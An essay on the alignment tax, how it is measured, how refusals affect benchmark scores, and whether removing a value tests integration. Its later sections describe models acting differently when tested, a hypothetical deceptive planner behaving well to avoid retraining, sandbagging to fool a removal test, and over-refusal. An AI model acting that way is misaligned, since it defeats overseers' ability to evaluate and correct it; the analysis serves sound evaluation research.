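# The alignment tax as a test of whether an AI's values are integrated or imposed

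## What an alignment tax is and how it is measured

An alignment tax is the performance that an artificial intelligence system loses when its developer makes it safe. If a language model solves 70 of 100 programming problems before its developer trains it to decline dangerous requests, and 66 afterwards, the tax is four points. Developers have worried about the tax mostly because customers may switch to a rival that skipped the safety work. Some writers have recently used it as a test of whether a model's values are part of its thinking or only restrain its output. Any such test depends on measuring the tax accurately, which is harder than the subtraction in this example suggests.

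### Training and scoring a language model

A language model is a program that predicts text using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. In pretraining, developers run enormous quantities of text through the model while an algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions of what comes next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The result is a base model, which has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of programming but does not reliably answer questions. It may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions in the same style, because both are plausible continuations.

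Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect requests paired with good responses, and the model learns to imitate the responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate the model's outputs, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgments. Training then shifts the language model toward outputs that the reward model scores highly. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), this can improve safety because harmless answers become more likely if raters consistently reward them. But RLHF aimed at helpfulness also turns an erratic base model into a usable one. Much of the difficulty in measuring an alignment tax arises because the same procedure can make a model both safer and more useful.

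For mathematics and code, developers can replace the human raters with an automatic check of the answer. They use rewards from such checks to train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and the score is typically the percentage a model gets right. Nobody can test a model on everything, so the score is used to estimate its ability on other tasks. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says this inference requires that the model did not train on the test material and that it learned the concepts the test targets. Developers who train on much of the internet often cannot confirm that the test material was absent from their training data. Since an alignment tax is a difference between two scores, an error that inflates both equally cancels out, but nothing guarantees that the inflation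 is equal.

### From development time to test scores

The idea of an alignment tax is older than the measurements of it. According to *Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes*, it came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano popularized the term. Yudkowsky's February 2017 essay, listed in EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, argues that aligning an advanced AI adds significantly to its development time. Christiano later distinguished paying the tax, for instance by getting developers to coordinate on bearing it, from reducing it through methods that are easier to align. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes a range from no tax, where nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, to the maximum tax, where aligning a system removes all its usefulness.

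Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), at the AI company Anthropic, tested for an alignment tax in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They ran the same tests on their models with and without a prompt of about 4,600 words, made up of fourteen invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On two sets of Python problems, the smaller models did worse with the prompt, while the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, models of every size did slightly worse with the prompt. That loss deserves little weight, because changes in the formatting of the Lambada questions affected the scores much more than the prompt did. A prompt is also a mild intervention, and Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive ones might still reduce performance.

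*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Jan Leike, 2022) separates three kinds of alignment tax that had been treated as one. A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do, compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and money spent on alignment, such as researchers' time and payment for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one aligned enough to release. Leike, then at OpenAI, guessed that aligning InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost 5 to 20 percent of what GPT-3 had cost to develop, and he put the delay at about nine months.

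Only the performance tax matters for a question about values, because a change in a model's test scores might bear on how its commitments relate to its abilities, while a rater's wages do not. From here on, "alignment tax" means only lost performance. Leike would prefer to express even this as the extra compute needed to make up the loss. If a safe model has to produce two answers to every problem and keep the better one to regain its old score, its tax is 100 percent. That unit is useful to a buyer, but researchers more often report the loss in benchmark points.

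### Choosing a baseline

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) writes the tax as a subtraction, with the pretrained model as the baseline. In general form:

*alignment tax = score of the baseline model − score of the safe model*

A positive alignment tax means that making the model safe lowered its performance, and a negative one means that performance improved as a result. *SAVeR²* (2026), which deals with reasoning models, subtracts in the opposite order, taking the score after safety training minus the score before it, so a loss is negative. Every tax quoted from here on is baseline minus safe model, with the sign reversed where the source subtracted the other way.

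The raw pretrained model is an easy baseline to define, and Leike uses it too. But a comparison with it measures the effect of all training after pretraining, including training to follow instructions. Leike reports that in OpenAI's tests, people on average preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 base model. By that measure the tax is very negative, but the result doesn't show whether safety training contributed anything. A base model may also include some safety work. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic data to the pretraining mix to make a model better aligned, and a model pretrained that way has some of its alignment before fine-tuning begins.

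A stricter comparison uses a helpful-only model, which has had all of the training in usefulness and none of the training in safety. OpenAI made one from GPT-4o by filtering safety-related requests and refusals out of the fine-tuning data and then rewarding the model for answering every query (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). For a cleaner comparison, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, fine-tuned two copies of one base model on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions. The only difference was that one copy also received 20,000 more ordinary instructions, while the other received 20,000 safety examples in English.

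Even so, a helpful-only model is not a neutral baseline, because rewarding a model for complying with harmful requests is itself an intervention. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* notes that researchers have not studied the side effects of this training carefully. The model might, for example, start to respond harmfully to benign questions. If the training also damages the model's abilities, a tax measured against that model will be too low.

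The remaining candidate is the best unsafe model the developer could have built with the same resources. LessWrong's definition suggests this baseline, since it compares the cost of an aligned system with that of "building an unaligned alternative". One of Leike's examples suggests it too. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses, and Leike counts this as a performance tax because the model did worse than it could have done without them. DALL·E 2 without the restrictions is easy enough to imagine, but usually nobody has built the alternative, so its score is a guess about what a team would have done with the time and computing it spent on safety.

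An invented example makes the difference concrete. A developer has a safe model that solves 64 of 100 programming problems.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Safe model's score | Alignment tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pretrained model | 40 | 64 | −24 |
| Same model trained only to be helpful | 70 | 64 | +6 |
| Best unsafe model the developer could have built (estimate) | 75 | 64 | +11 |

The safety-trained model scores 24 points higher than the raw model but 6 points lower than the helpful-only model, because helpfulness training added 30 points and safety training removed 6. The alignment tax is therefore −24 measured against the raw model and 6 measured against the helpful-only model. Someone arguing that safety and ability grow together could quote the −24 accurately, but it wouldn't support the argument, because the gain came from helpfulness training.

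The choice of baseline also mattered for a real product in 2026, when Anthropic re-released its model Claude Fable 5 with an added filter for cybersecurity requests. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that the re-released model scored 54.8 percent on APEX-SWE, the company's software engineering benchmark. That was roughly 10 points below the model's own June score, but 9.5 points above the score of Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable Anthropic model.

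The measured tax also depends on the choice of tasks. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), one method of training on pairs of better and worse answers left a model's performance roughly unchanged on information extraction, slightly reduced it on a task in the data format JSON, and severely reduced it on a routing task. Averaging the three results would hide these differences. None of the tasks was safety-critical, and the result may not carry over to tasks that are. Yoon and colleagues point out that ordinary benchmarks rarely contain anything that triggers a model's safety training, so a drop on such a benchmark reflects side effects like forgotten knowledge. To measure the effect of the safety behavior itself, they used harmless questions that sound dangerous.

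### Scoring a refusal

Models often refuse questions of that sort, and there is no obvious way to score a refusal. It is a failure if the request was harmless, which developers call over-refusal, but the intended result of training if the request was dangerous. Benchmarks in biology or computer security contain many items that were written as exam questions but look risky to the model's developers.

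Claude Fable 5 shows how much the treatment of refusals can affect a benchmark score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two configurations of one model with the same weights. Mythos 5 goes to vetted partners, while Fable 5 goes to the public with added classifiers, automated filters that screen for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. Depending on how a tester accessed the model, a blocked request was either refused or sent to Claude Opus 4.8 for an answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how evaluators handled these requests. The testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18 percent when Opus 4.8 filled in for it and 55.56 percent when every refusal counted as a failure, a fall from second place to 94th. The same change lowered its score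 on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14 to 74.92.

The same problem affected the successor model in September. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that substitute models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks on the SRE Bench benchmark, and that counting those tasks as failures cut the score from 22.90 to 10.69 percent.

Neither rule isolates what the model can do, because the higher figure includes another model's work and the lower one counts blocked questions as wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) used the mixed score, with another model substituting in about 8 percent of tasks. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, also reported results for only the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone. That is a fair comparison between models, but it leaves out the subjects in which the safeguard has an effect.

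Fable 5's filters are separate from the weights it shares with Mythos 5, so the points lost on GPQA Diamond are an effect of the filters and not evidence about the model's own dispositions. Anthropic chose to accept this loss. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company expected to block many legitimate biology requests and went ahead because misuse could be catastrophic.

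Refusals that come from the model itself are also hard to score. When OpenAI tested how often Anthropic's models made things up in 2025, the models declined to answer as much as 70 percent of the time. OpenAI took this as a sign that the models were aware of their uncertainty, but also as a limit on their usefulness. Such caution will count as a tax if a test gives no marks for declining, but it may count as a gain if the test deducts enough marks for wrong answers.

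*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), also from OpenAI, instead scores each response for safety and scores only the safe ones for helpfulness. A response that withholds the dangerous part but offers safety advice can then earn some credit. But because each model's unsafe responses are excluded, two models' helpfulness averages may cover different sets of responses.

A small tax can also mean that the safety training did not work. Yoon and colleagues had another language model judge which of their two matched copies gave the more helpful answer. The judge preferred the copy trained without safety data in 57.9 percent of the English comparisons, but in only 41.6 percent on average across Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. The safety examples were all in English, and Yoon and colleagues attribute the lower tax in the other languages to safety behavior that was seldom triggered.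 *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such evaluations, therefore recommends measuring safety and usefulness together.

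## The proposal that a value is integrated if removing it hurts performance

Developers normally try to keep an alignment tax small, but some writers think it could also be evidence of whether a value is integrated or imposed. They suggest removing a commitment (a stable disposition to act by a value or rule, such as not lying) from a model and then testing the model on tasks that don't call for that commitment, such as algebra or scheduling. If the scores fall, the model's performance depended on the commitment, and these writers conclude that the value was integrated, meaning that it took part in how the model understood and solved problems. If the scores don't change, they conclude that the value was imposed and only limited the output of an otherwise unchanged system.

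### Where the idea comes from

Advocates of the idea argue that current methods leave a model's values outside its thinking. Filters and rules have to anticipate every way of misusing the model, while an attacker needs to find only one gap. Training with rewards teaches the model to produce whatever scores well, which may differ from what the developer wanted. The advocates would rather have a model that nobody can strip of its values without also removing much of its ability. They point out that safety and ability already seem to overlap inside existing models, which other researchers mostly regard as a nuisance. The most ambitious version of the idea would deliberately make ability depend on values, by having a model rehearse its values after each round of learning new skills until the two are hard to separate. So far, it is only a prediction that such training would have this effect.

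*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, makes a related claim about adding safety rather than removing it. LessWrong's scale runs from no tax to the maximum tax, and the post adds a case better than no tax, in which an AI system is more capable because of its alignment properties. Part of the appeal is commercial. If companies are going to build the most capable systems they can, they would adopt a safety method that also raised capability without needing to be persuaded. The post's main example is RLHF, which made models both less toxic and much more useful, and which companies adopted because they needed it to compete. The post also expresses hope for systems that "inextricably" encode a regard for other agents' interests, instead of systems with security measures added on.

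Several commenters disputed the RLHF example. One argued that raters tend to reward helpfulness and good conduct together. The commenter doubted that a model would lose any ability if its developer told raters to prefer helpful answers and ignore harmlessness, and thought it would probably gain some. The authors replied that RLHF inherently improves both, and that GPT-4 differs from its base model in far more than a few refusals. That is true, but the objection was about where the gain came from, which only a comparison with a helpful-only model could settle.

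The same commenter had proposed having an AI agent think through the consequences of an action before taking it. Checking whether the action will work should make the agent more capable. Checking whether the action is also ethical takes slightly longer, so the ethical check carries a small alignment tax even if the habit as a whole improves performance.

Another commenter objected that RLHF hides alignment failures by training models to avoid whatever people can recognize as bad. The authors disagreed that RLHF makes current models less aligned, and noted that such training is largely why these models don't tell anyone who asks how to make anthrax. The objector still has a point about values, because a model that has learned what raters object to could earn the same ratings as a model that cares about harm.

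Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* also contrasts imposed values with genuinely held ones. The document, which Anthropic released in January 2026 and uses in training, describes the character the company wants its model Claude to have. Anthropic expects merely imposed values to be brittle, since they may crack under pressure or their holder may rationalize them away. It expects values that the holder has understood, examined and endorsed to be sturdier. The company hopes Claude will come to treat safety as part of its own goals and not as an external constraint.

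This account does not use benchmark scores. A model could endorse a value on reflection and do algebra equally well without it, so the values a model genuinely holds may differ from those its performance depends on. Anthropic also does not rely on endorsement alone. It wants Claude to stay safe even if Claude rejects the reasons for safety, and it lists some things that Claude should never do. Anthropic acknowledges that it may be restricting a trustworthy model because it cannot yet verify that the model is trustworthy. A working test for integration would be very useful to a developer in that position.

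### Why watching the model is not enough

The obvious alternative is to put a model in tempting situations and see what it does, but models sometimes notice that they are being tested and act differently. Anthropic found that its models did this in some evaluations, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Pre-release tests also indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

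A model that suspects it is being tested can look worse than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reason about the test they are in, and that respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better on the tests still tended to do better in use, so the tests were still somewhat useful for comparing models. But a developer cannot tell what a particular model values from its behavior in tests alone.

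A removal experiment looks attractive by comparison because researchers don't have to tempt the model or convince it that a staged situation is real. They change the model's internals and measure how well it performs ordinary tasks.

### Installation cost and removal cost

The experiment compares a model at three stages: before safety training, after it, and after researchers have removed the commitment. They can then measure two different losses in performance, one from the safety training and one from removing the commitment.

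*installation cost = score before − score after*

*removal cost = score after − score with the commitment removed*

The alignment tax here is the performance a model loses through safety training, compared with the same model before that training. A negative tax means that the training improved performance. A commitment is load-bearing if removing it would make the model perform worse.

If removing a value exactly undoes the training that installed it, the model returns to its earlier state and its earlier score. Removal then changes performance by the same amount as installation did, in the opposite direction. For example, if honesty training added 2 points, removing the honesty loses those 2 points. Without an exact undo, the two changes can vary independently, as these invented scores show.

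| | Before | After | Removed | Installation cost | Removal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training helped, exact undo | 66 | 68 | 66 | −2 | +2 |
| Training hurt, exact undo | 70 | 68 | 70 | +2 | −2 |
| Training hurt, and so did removal | 70 | 68 | 66 | +2 | +2 |
| Training helped, and the gain survived removal | 66 | 68 | 68 | −2 | 0 |

In the model that went from 70 to 68 to 66, safety training lowered the score by 2 points, and removing the resulting commitment lowered it by another 2. Adding the two formulas cancels the middle score, which leaves the score before training minus the score with the commitment removed. If the removal exactly undid the training, that difference would be zero. Here the difference is 4, because the model ended up 4 points below its starting score.

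Two different histories could produce those numbers. The removal may have been clumsy and broken something unrelated, or safety training may have reorganized the model so that it relies on the commitment for some tasks and has lost its older way of doing them. Similarly, a company that moves its records from paper to a database may work more slowly as a result, and more slowly still if someone deletes the database, because the paper records are gone. In the second case, the model's performance does depend on the commitment, although the model performed better before it had one.

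Conversely, a performance gain can remain after the value that produced it is removed. Training in honesty might teach a model to check its work, and the model might keep checking even after it stops being honest. In that case, a negative alignment tax is not evidence that the model's performance depends on its honesty. So RLHF could have made models more capable, as the 2024 post argues, without making their good behavior hard to remove.

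### The argument and its premises

The inference from a removal experiment to a reliable value takes four premises.

1. Researchers can remove the commitment without directly changing anything else.
2. The fall in performance comes from losing the commitment and not from damage done along the way.
3. If a model's performance depends on a value, the value is integrated.
4. An integrated value is reliable, so the model will go on acting by it under pressure and in unfamiliar situations.

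It may not be possible to remove one commitment without changing others. Anthropic believes that training Claude even on quite narrow behavior often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who it is. For example, if Claude were trained to recommend professional help whenever emotional topics come up, even where this doesn't serve the person, it might generalize and become a model that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. If adding one rule can change that much, removing one may as well. The more thoroughly a value is integrated, the harder it should be to remove by itself, so the experiment would isolate imposed values more cleanly than the integrated ones that researchers hope to find.

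The best reply takes the word "load-bearing" literally. Removing a wall can bring down the roof even if nobody touches the roof. Likewise, researchers need to remove only the commitment, and whatever fails afterwards is evidence of what depended on it. This rescues the premise in principle. In practice, researchers have to distinguish the commitment from the abilities that depend on it, in a network with billions of parameters and no map of what they do.

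Experimenters also have to check that the commitment is gone. A jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training should prevent, may only make a harmful request look harmless. In that case the model still has the commitment, so the fact that it remains useful doesn't show how removing the commitment would affect its performance.

Even a well-targeted removal can do unrelated damage, since random changes to a network's parameters can also lower its scores. To control for this, researchers can make a change of the same size somewhere unrelated to the value and subtract the loss it causes. If removing honesty lowers a score by 2 points and the matched change lowers it by 1.5, the loss of honesty can explain only the remaining half point. Researchers can also restore the value and see whether the scores recover. Both controls have weaknesses, since two changes of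 equal size may affect parts of unequal importance, and the retraining that restores honesty may also repair unrelated damage. Still, a drop in performance reported without any control is almost no evidence that the value was integrated.

Even if removing the value does hurt performance, the value may have no part in the model's thinking. Some cars have an immobilizer wired so that the engine won't start if a thief rips the device out. The immobilizer contributes nothing to burning fuel, and the car depends on it only because somebody designed it that way. Researchers have similarly designed language models to fail when someone removes their safety training. Dependence can also arise by accident, if the training data mixes a value with a skill. Those who want to engineer integration accept that much of the overlap between values and skills in today's models probably arose this way.

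Proponents respond by asking for more evidence than a lower score. If honesty is part of how a model solves problems, removing it should hurt performance most on tasks where the model has to notice its own errors, such as long proofs, and hardly at all on naming capital cities. Researchers could also trace the model's computation to see whether it uses its representation of other people's welfare to make decisions. These findings would be much better evidence than a drop in the overall score. But relying on them gives up a good part of the original proposal, because the drop would then mostly help researchers decide where to look.

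Developers care most about the inference from integration to reliability, which is also doubtful. A value can shape how someone thinks and still be outweighed, as when a person who cares about honesty lies to spare a friend. A drop in performance also doesn't protect a model from having a value removed unless the drop is large. An attacker who wants help with one crime may not mind if the model scores 2 points lower on a mathematics benchmark. Advocates can reply that a large enough drop would deter attackers, and that a value spread through everything a model does has no single part to remove.

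But the advocates admit that if training makes values persistent, it will do so for whichever values the model acquired, including subtly wrong ones, and misalignment might become as robust as alignment. A developer who discovered a flaw in a value that the model's performance depended on would have to choose between keeping the flaw and damaging the model. Anthropic, by contrast, ranks Claude's support for human oversight above its other values, because training is imperfect and people may need to correct a model that has turned out badly.

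### Whether a tax shows that a value was imposed

Someone might also make the reverse inference that, because safety training lowered the model's scores, its values must be holding back its performance.

People don't usually judge each other's values by whether removing them would hurt performance. A roofer who truthfully tells customers that their roof will last another ten years earns less than one who sells them a new roof. Her honesty costs her money, and most people would take that as a sign that it is really hers.

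A distinction in ethics helps to explain why a loss in performance doesn't show whether a value is integrated. Aristotle, in *The Nicomachean Ethics*, contrasts a temperate man with a self-controlled one. Neither does anything contrary to reason for the sake of bodily pleasures, but the self-controlled man has bad desires that he resists, while the temperate man has none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* explains that modern virtue ethicists apply the same contrast to honesty. Someone may own up to a mistake because hiding it would be dishonest, yet find it hard to do. A fully honest person would own up without the struggle. Both take the same blame for the mistake, so an observer can't use the blame to tell them apart.

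The self-controlled person does have to make an extra effort to resist. A model might do something similar if it worked out a harmful answer and then had to suppress it. That extra work would be a better sign of an imposed value than the alignment tax as a whole. But a benchmark score combines the performance a model loses by acting well with any it loses through suppression, so developers can't separate the two from the score.

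A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* argued more generally that aligning an agent to goals other than its own must tax it. An agent that pursues only goal A will do at least as well at A as an equally able agent that also cares about B, because the second agent will sometimes accept less A in return for more B. Suppose one plan yields 10 units of A and none of B, while another yields 8 units of A and 5 of B. An agent that wants only A picks the first plan. An agent that values both equally picks the second, for a total of 13, and scores 2 lower on a benchmark that measures only A.

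The post's reply was that developers should build the interests of others into the agent's own goals, so that it isn't serving anyone else's, and that many social skills probably depend on such an architecture. Building in those interests doesn't by itself remove the alignment tax, because an agent that wholeheartedly wants both A and B still ends up with 8 units of A. An integrated value can therefore carry a positive tax. The social skills could remove it, since an agent that understands other people well may think of plans that a selfish agent would miss, including one that yields 11 units of A. Experiments are needed to determine whether caring about others brings enough extra skill to make up for the lost units of A.

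### Filters, honesty as a skill, and deceptive planners

An output filter should be an easy case for the removal test. Removing the separate filters from Claude Fable 5 doesn't change how good the model is at algebra, and it lets the model answer more questions about biology. The filters therefore correctly count as imposed under the test.

The test can wrongly classify a separate program as integrated. For example, a filter might find security holes in a model's code and send the code back for another attempt. Because this improves the final code, removing the filter lowers the score, and the test counts the filter as integrated. Researchers can avoid this mistake by testing the model without any software around it.

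Honesty is harder to classify because part of it is a skill. A model that tracks its own uncertainty will catch more of its own mistakes in a proof. If researchers removed the model's honesty and its mathematics got worse, they might have removed this tracking, which a competent liar also needs in order to steer others away from the truth. To show that the model's performance depended on honesty toward other people, the researchers would have to remove its willingness to tell the truth without changing its internal record of what is true.

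Some definitions of alignment make the problem worse. *Alignment and capabilities*, a post on the EA Forum, points out that alignment often means getting a system to do what its programmer or user intends. People who build a chess program intend it to win, so a program that wins more games is both better aligned and more capable. Removing alignment in this sense lowers performance by definition, so the drop is not evidence about the system's values.

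The most troubling case is a model that behaves well only because it has calculated that good behavior serves its goals. Suppose the model has a goal its developers would never approve of, and it plans well enough to conclude that telling the truth and refusing harmful requests will keep them from retraining it. It has no separate disposition to be honest, so each time the question comes up, it works out again that honesty is the best strategy.

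Researchers now look for whatever produces the model's honest behavior and disable it. The part they disable is the model's general planning, because that produces the behavior. The model stops being reliably honest, and it also becomes bad at organizing a trip or designing a program. Its score drops from 68 to, say, 50. This 18-point drop would make honesty look deeply integrated in a model that doesn't value honesty at all. The researchers have taken the result to mean that planning depends on honesty, when in this model honest behavior depends on planning.

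A different kind of removal would give a different answer. If the researchers changed only the model's belief that honesty pays, it would start to lie and would plan as well as ever, at a removal cost of about zero. One costly removal therefore proves little. A commitment is load-bearing only if every way of removing it is costly, so the second formula needs a correction:

*removal cost = score after − highest score the model can keep once the commitment is gone*

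Finding one way to remove a commitment with little loss of performance is enough to refute the claim that performance depends on it, but failing to find one doesn't quite prove the claim, however many methods are tried. Researchers who knew which belief to change would already know that the model was deceptive, which is what they wanted to learn from the test.

Advocates of integration suggest a further check. In one version, an agent learns to divide resources fairly among ten simulated agents while fairness is useful to it. The researchers then remove the reward and the monitoring and see whether the agent keeps 80 percent for itself. A deceptive planner would probably reveal itself if it believed nobody was watching. But this is another behavioral test, and it works only on a model that doesn't suspect it is being tested.

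How much this case matters depends on whether training produces such models. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* gives one reason to expect them. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning that rewards outcomes, and enough of this training on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods could select for misaligned agents. The essay also concedes that researchers have not yet encountered the reasons for thinking this kind of problem will be hard to solve. A test for values therefore has to allow for the possibility of a deceptive planner, which the removal test handles badly.

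A model could also lower its score on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's 2026 risk report considers this possibility, as Kumari explains. A model might underperform because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly, or for a misaligned reason, such as improving its chances of deployment or reducing the monitoring it faces. Anthropic was concerned with tests of dangerous abilities, and sandbagging in algebra is more speculative, but the removal test would give a model a motive. A model that noticed an attempt to change its values, and wanted the developers to reverse the change, could deliberately answer a few questions wrong. If its real ability stayed at 68 but it scored 66, removing the commitment would appear to have lowered its performance by 2 points, and the commitment would appear to be integrated.

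A matched change elsewhere in the network wouldn't reveal sandbagging, because the model would have no reason to underperform after a change that left its values alone. Researchers could briefly train the edited model on correct answers to recover any ability it was holding back. But if the score returned to 68, they would still have to determine whether the model had stopped sandbagging or had relearned the material.

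## The geometry of overlap between safety and ability

A removal experiment shows how much a score changed, but not why. To predict the change, researchers need an account of how safety and ability relate inside a model. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) offers a geometric one. In this account, safety is a direction in a space, each ability is another direction, and the angle between them determines how much ability a model gains or loses as it becomes safer. The paper does not discuss removing a value, but the same geometry has implications for removal.

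### Safety and ability as directions

A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers. After each layer, its internal state is a list of numbers, 2,048 of them in one small model from Alibaba's Qwen family. This list, called a vector, marks a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Lengths and angles in that space work much as they do on a map.

Moving the state in a certain direction often changes one recognizable feature of the text. Early examples came from word vectors, which represent single words. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) recounts that subtracting "man" from "programmer" and adding "woman" gives roughly "homemaker". The gender and profession directions overlap, so changing one feature changes the other. Researchers can change two features independently only if the features' directions are at right angles.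 Language models have similar overlaps. For example, steering a model toward a positive tone also makes it refuse fewer harmful requests.

Young applies this picture to safety, using four quantities:

- *v* is the safety direction. Moving the state one unit along *v* makes the model one unit safer.
- *c* is the direction of an ability, such as mathematics. It is the direction in which a small move raises the model's score fastest.
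- *δ* is the shift that safety training produces in the model's state, averaged over many inputs.
- *B* is the budget, meaning the longest shift the training allows. Developers usually penalize a model for drifting far from its earlier behavior, which limits the length of *δ*.

Both *v* and *c* have length 1. If training moves the state a distance *s* along *v*, safety rises by *s* and ability changes by *s*·cos *α*, where *α* is the angle between the two directions. Similarly, a hiker who walks one kilometer on a heading 60° from north ends up half a kilometer farther north, because cos 60° = 0.5. On a heading 120° from north, the same walk ends half a kilometer farther south.

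Young then defines the alignment tax rate, *τ*. For a single ability it is the square of the cosine:

*τ = cos² α*

The rate *τ* is 0 when safety and ability are at right angles and 1 when they lie along the same line. When several abilities together span a subspace, *τ* is the squared length of the projection of *v* onto that subspace.

### The trade-off curve

A developer doesn't have to move the state straight along *v*. Young derives the largest gain in safety, *ΔS*, that a developer can get for any given change in ability, *ΔC*:

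*ΔS = ΔC·cos α + sin α·√(B² − ΔC²)*

The first term is the safety that comes along with the change in ability. The second comes from the rest of the budget. By Pythagoras's theorem, a shift of length *B* that goes *ΔC* along the ability direction has √(*B*² − *ΔC*²) left over at right angles to it, and sin *α* is the fraction of the leftover that counts as safety. With a budget of 1, the largest possible gains in safety are:

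| Angle | Ability falls by 0.5 | Ability stays the same | Ability rises by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 90° | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 120° | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

At 60°, the safest model the developer can make is also more capable than the original. At 120°, the safest model is less capable, and a developer who refuses to give up any ability can get at most 0.87 units of safety.

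At 0°, the sine is zero and the formula reduces to *ΔS = ΔC*, so each unit of safety brings a unit of ability. Yet Young describes this as the hardest case, in which safety comes at a "nearly one-to-one capability cost". The formula gives that cost at 180°, where *ΔS = −ΔC*. Young's description would make sense if *v* pointed toward danger and the developer wanted to move the state backward along it. Some of Young's examples fit this reading, such as skill at persuasive writing that is also skill at manipulation. But the theory defines a move along *v* as a gain in safety, so 0° is the best case for anyone who hopes that values and abilities support each other.

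Young recognizes that safety and ability can rise together. A corollary on negative taxes shows that if a planned improvement in ability points partly toward safety, the developer gets more safety than the leftover budget alone would provide. At 60°, a developer who leaves ability unchanged can gain 0.87 units of safety, while one who aims for an ability gain of 0.1 can gain 0.91.

The corollary describes an improvement in ability that increases safety, whereas the removal test looks for ability that depends on safety. The angle between *v* and *c* can't distinguish the two, because it is the same whichever vector it is measured from. The deceptive planner's honest behavior depended on its planning, but not the reverse, and an angle can't represent that one-way dependence.

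### What the angle implies for removal

Suppose that safety training moved a model's state a distance *s* along *v*, and researchers now move it back. Ability changes by −*s*·cos *α*. For *s* = 1:

| Angle | Change in ability on adding safety | Change in ability on removing it | Tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 120° | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0.25 |

At 60°, the model's ability seems to depend on the value, since removing the value lowers ability by half a unit. At 90°, removing it makes no difference, which advocates of the test would take as a sign that the value is imposed. At 120°, removing it makes the model better at the task.

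The tax rate is 0.25 at both 60° and 120°, because squaring a cosine removes its minus sign. So the rate measures how much safety and ability overlap, but not whether a value supports ability or reduces it. The name "tax rate" is also misleading, because there is no alignment tax at 60°, and at 120° the model loses half a unit of ability for each unit of safety, rather than a quarter.

The missing sign also affects how Young interprets earlier experiments. Other researchers had found that safety training damaged reasoning more than other abilities. Young says the theory predicts this because reasoning and safety share machinery, which gives reasoning a high tax rate. But a high rate would be equally consistent with safety training improving reasoning the most. Young rightly offers these matches as illustrations, not as evidence for the theory.

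Averaging over abilities can hide the effect completely. If safety is 60° from mathematics and 120° from persuasive writing, adding a unit of safety raises the mathematics score by 0.5 and lowers the persuasive writing score by 0.5. Removing it reverses both changes, so the average score stays the same in either case.

### One value, installed in three ways

So far the shift has run straight along *v*. A developer could instead choose a shift at right angles to ability, which makes the model safer without changing its ability at all. Young calculates the most safety available this way:

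*free gain = B·√(1 − τ)*

With a budget of 1 and an angle of 60° between the safety and ability directions, a shift can raise safety by 0.87 without changing ability. Several training methods aim for shifts of this kind. Because such a shift has no component along the ability direction, undoing it doesn't reduce ability either.

Imagine three developers who each want to add 0.5 units of safety to the same model, with safety 60° from ability:

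| Direction of the shift | Length of the shift | Change in ability | Change in ability on exact undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight along *v* | 0.50 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| At right angles to ability | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| Partly against ability | 1.00 | −0.50 | +0.50 |

The three finished models are equally safe and have the same safety direction, but a removal test would classify the value as load-bearing in the first, imposed in the second and harmful to ability in the third. The result depends on how the developer trained the value into the model as well as on which value it is. An experiment on one model could therefore show, at most, that honesty is load-bearing as that model's developer trained it.

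The change in ability also depends on the removal method. Researchers who don't know how a developer installed the value can't undo the shift exactly, so they might push the state 0.5 units back along *v*. Ability then falls by 0.25 in all three models. In the second model, whose ability safety training hadn't changed, the loss would come entirely from the researchers' method.

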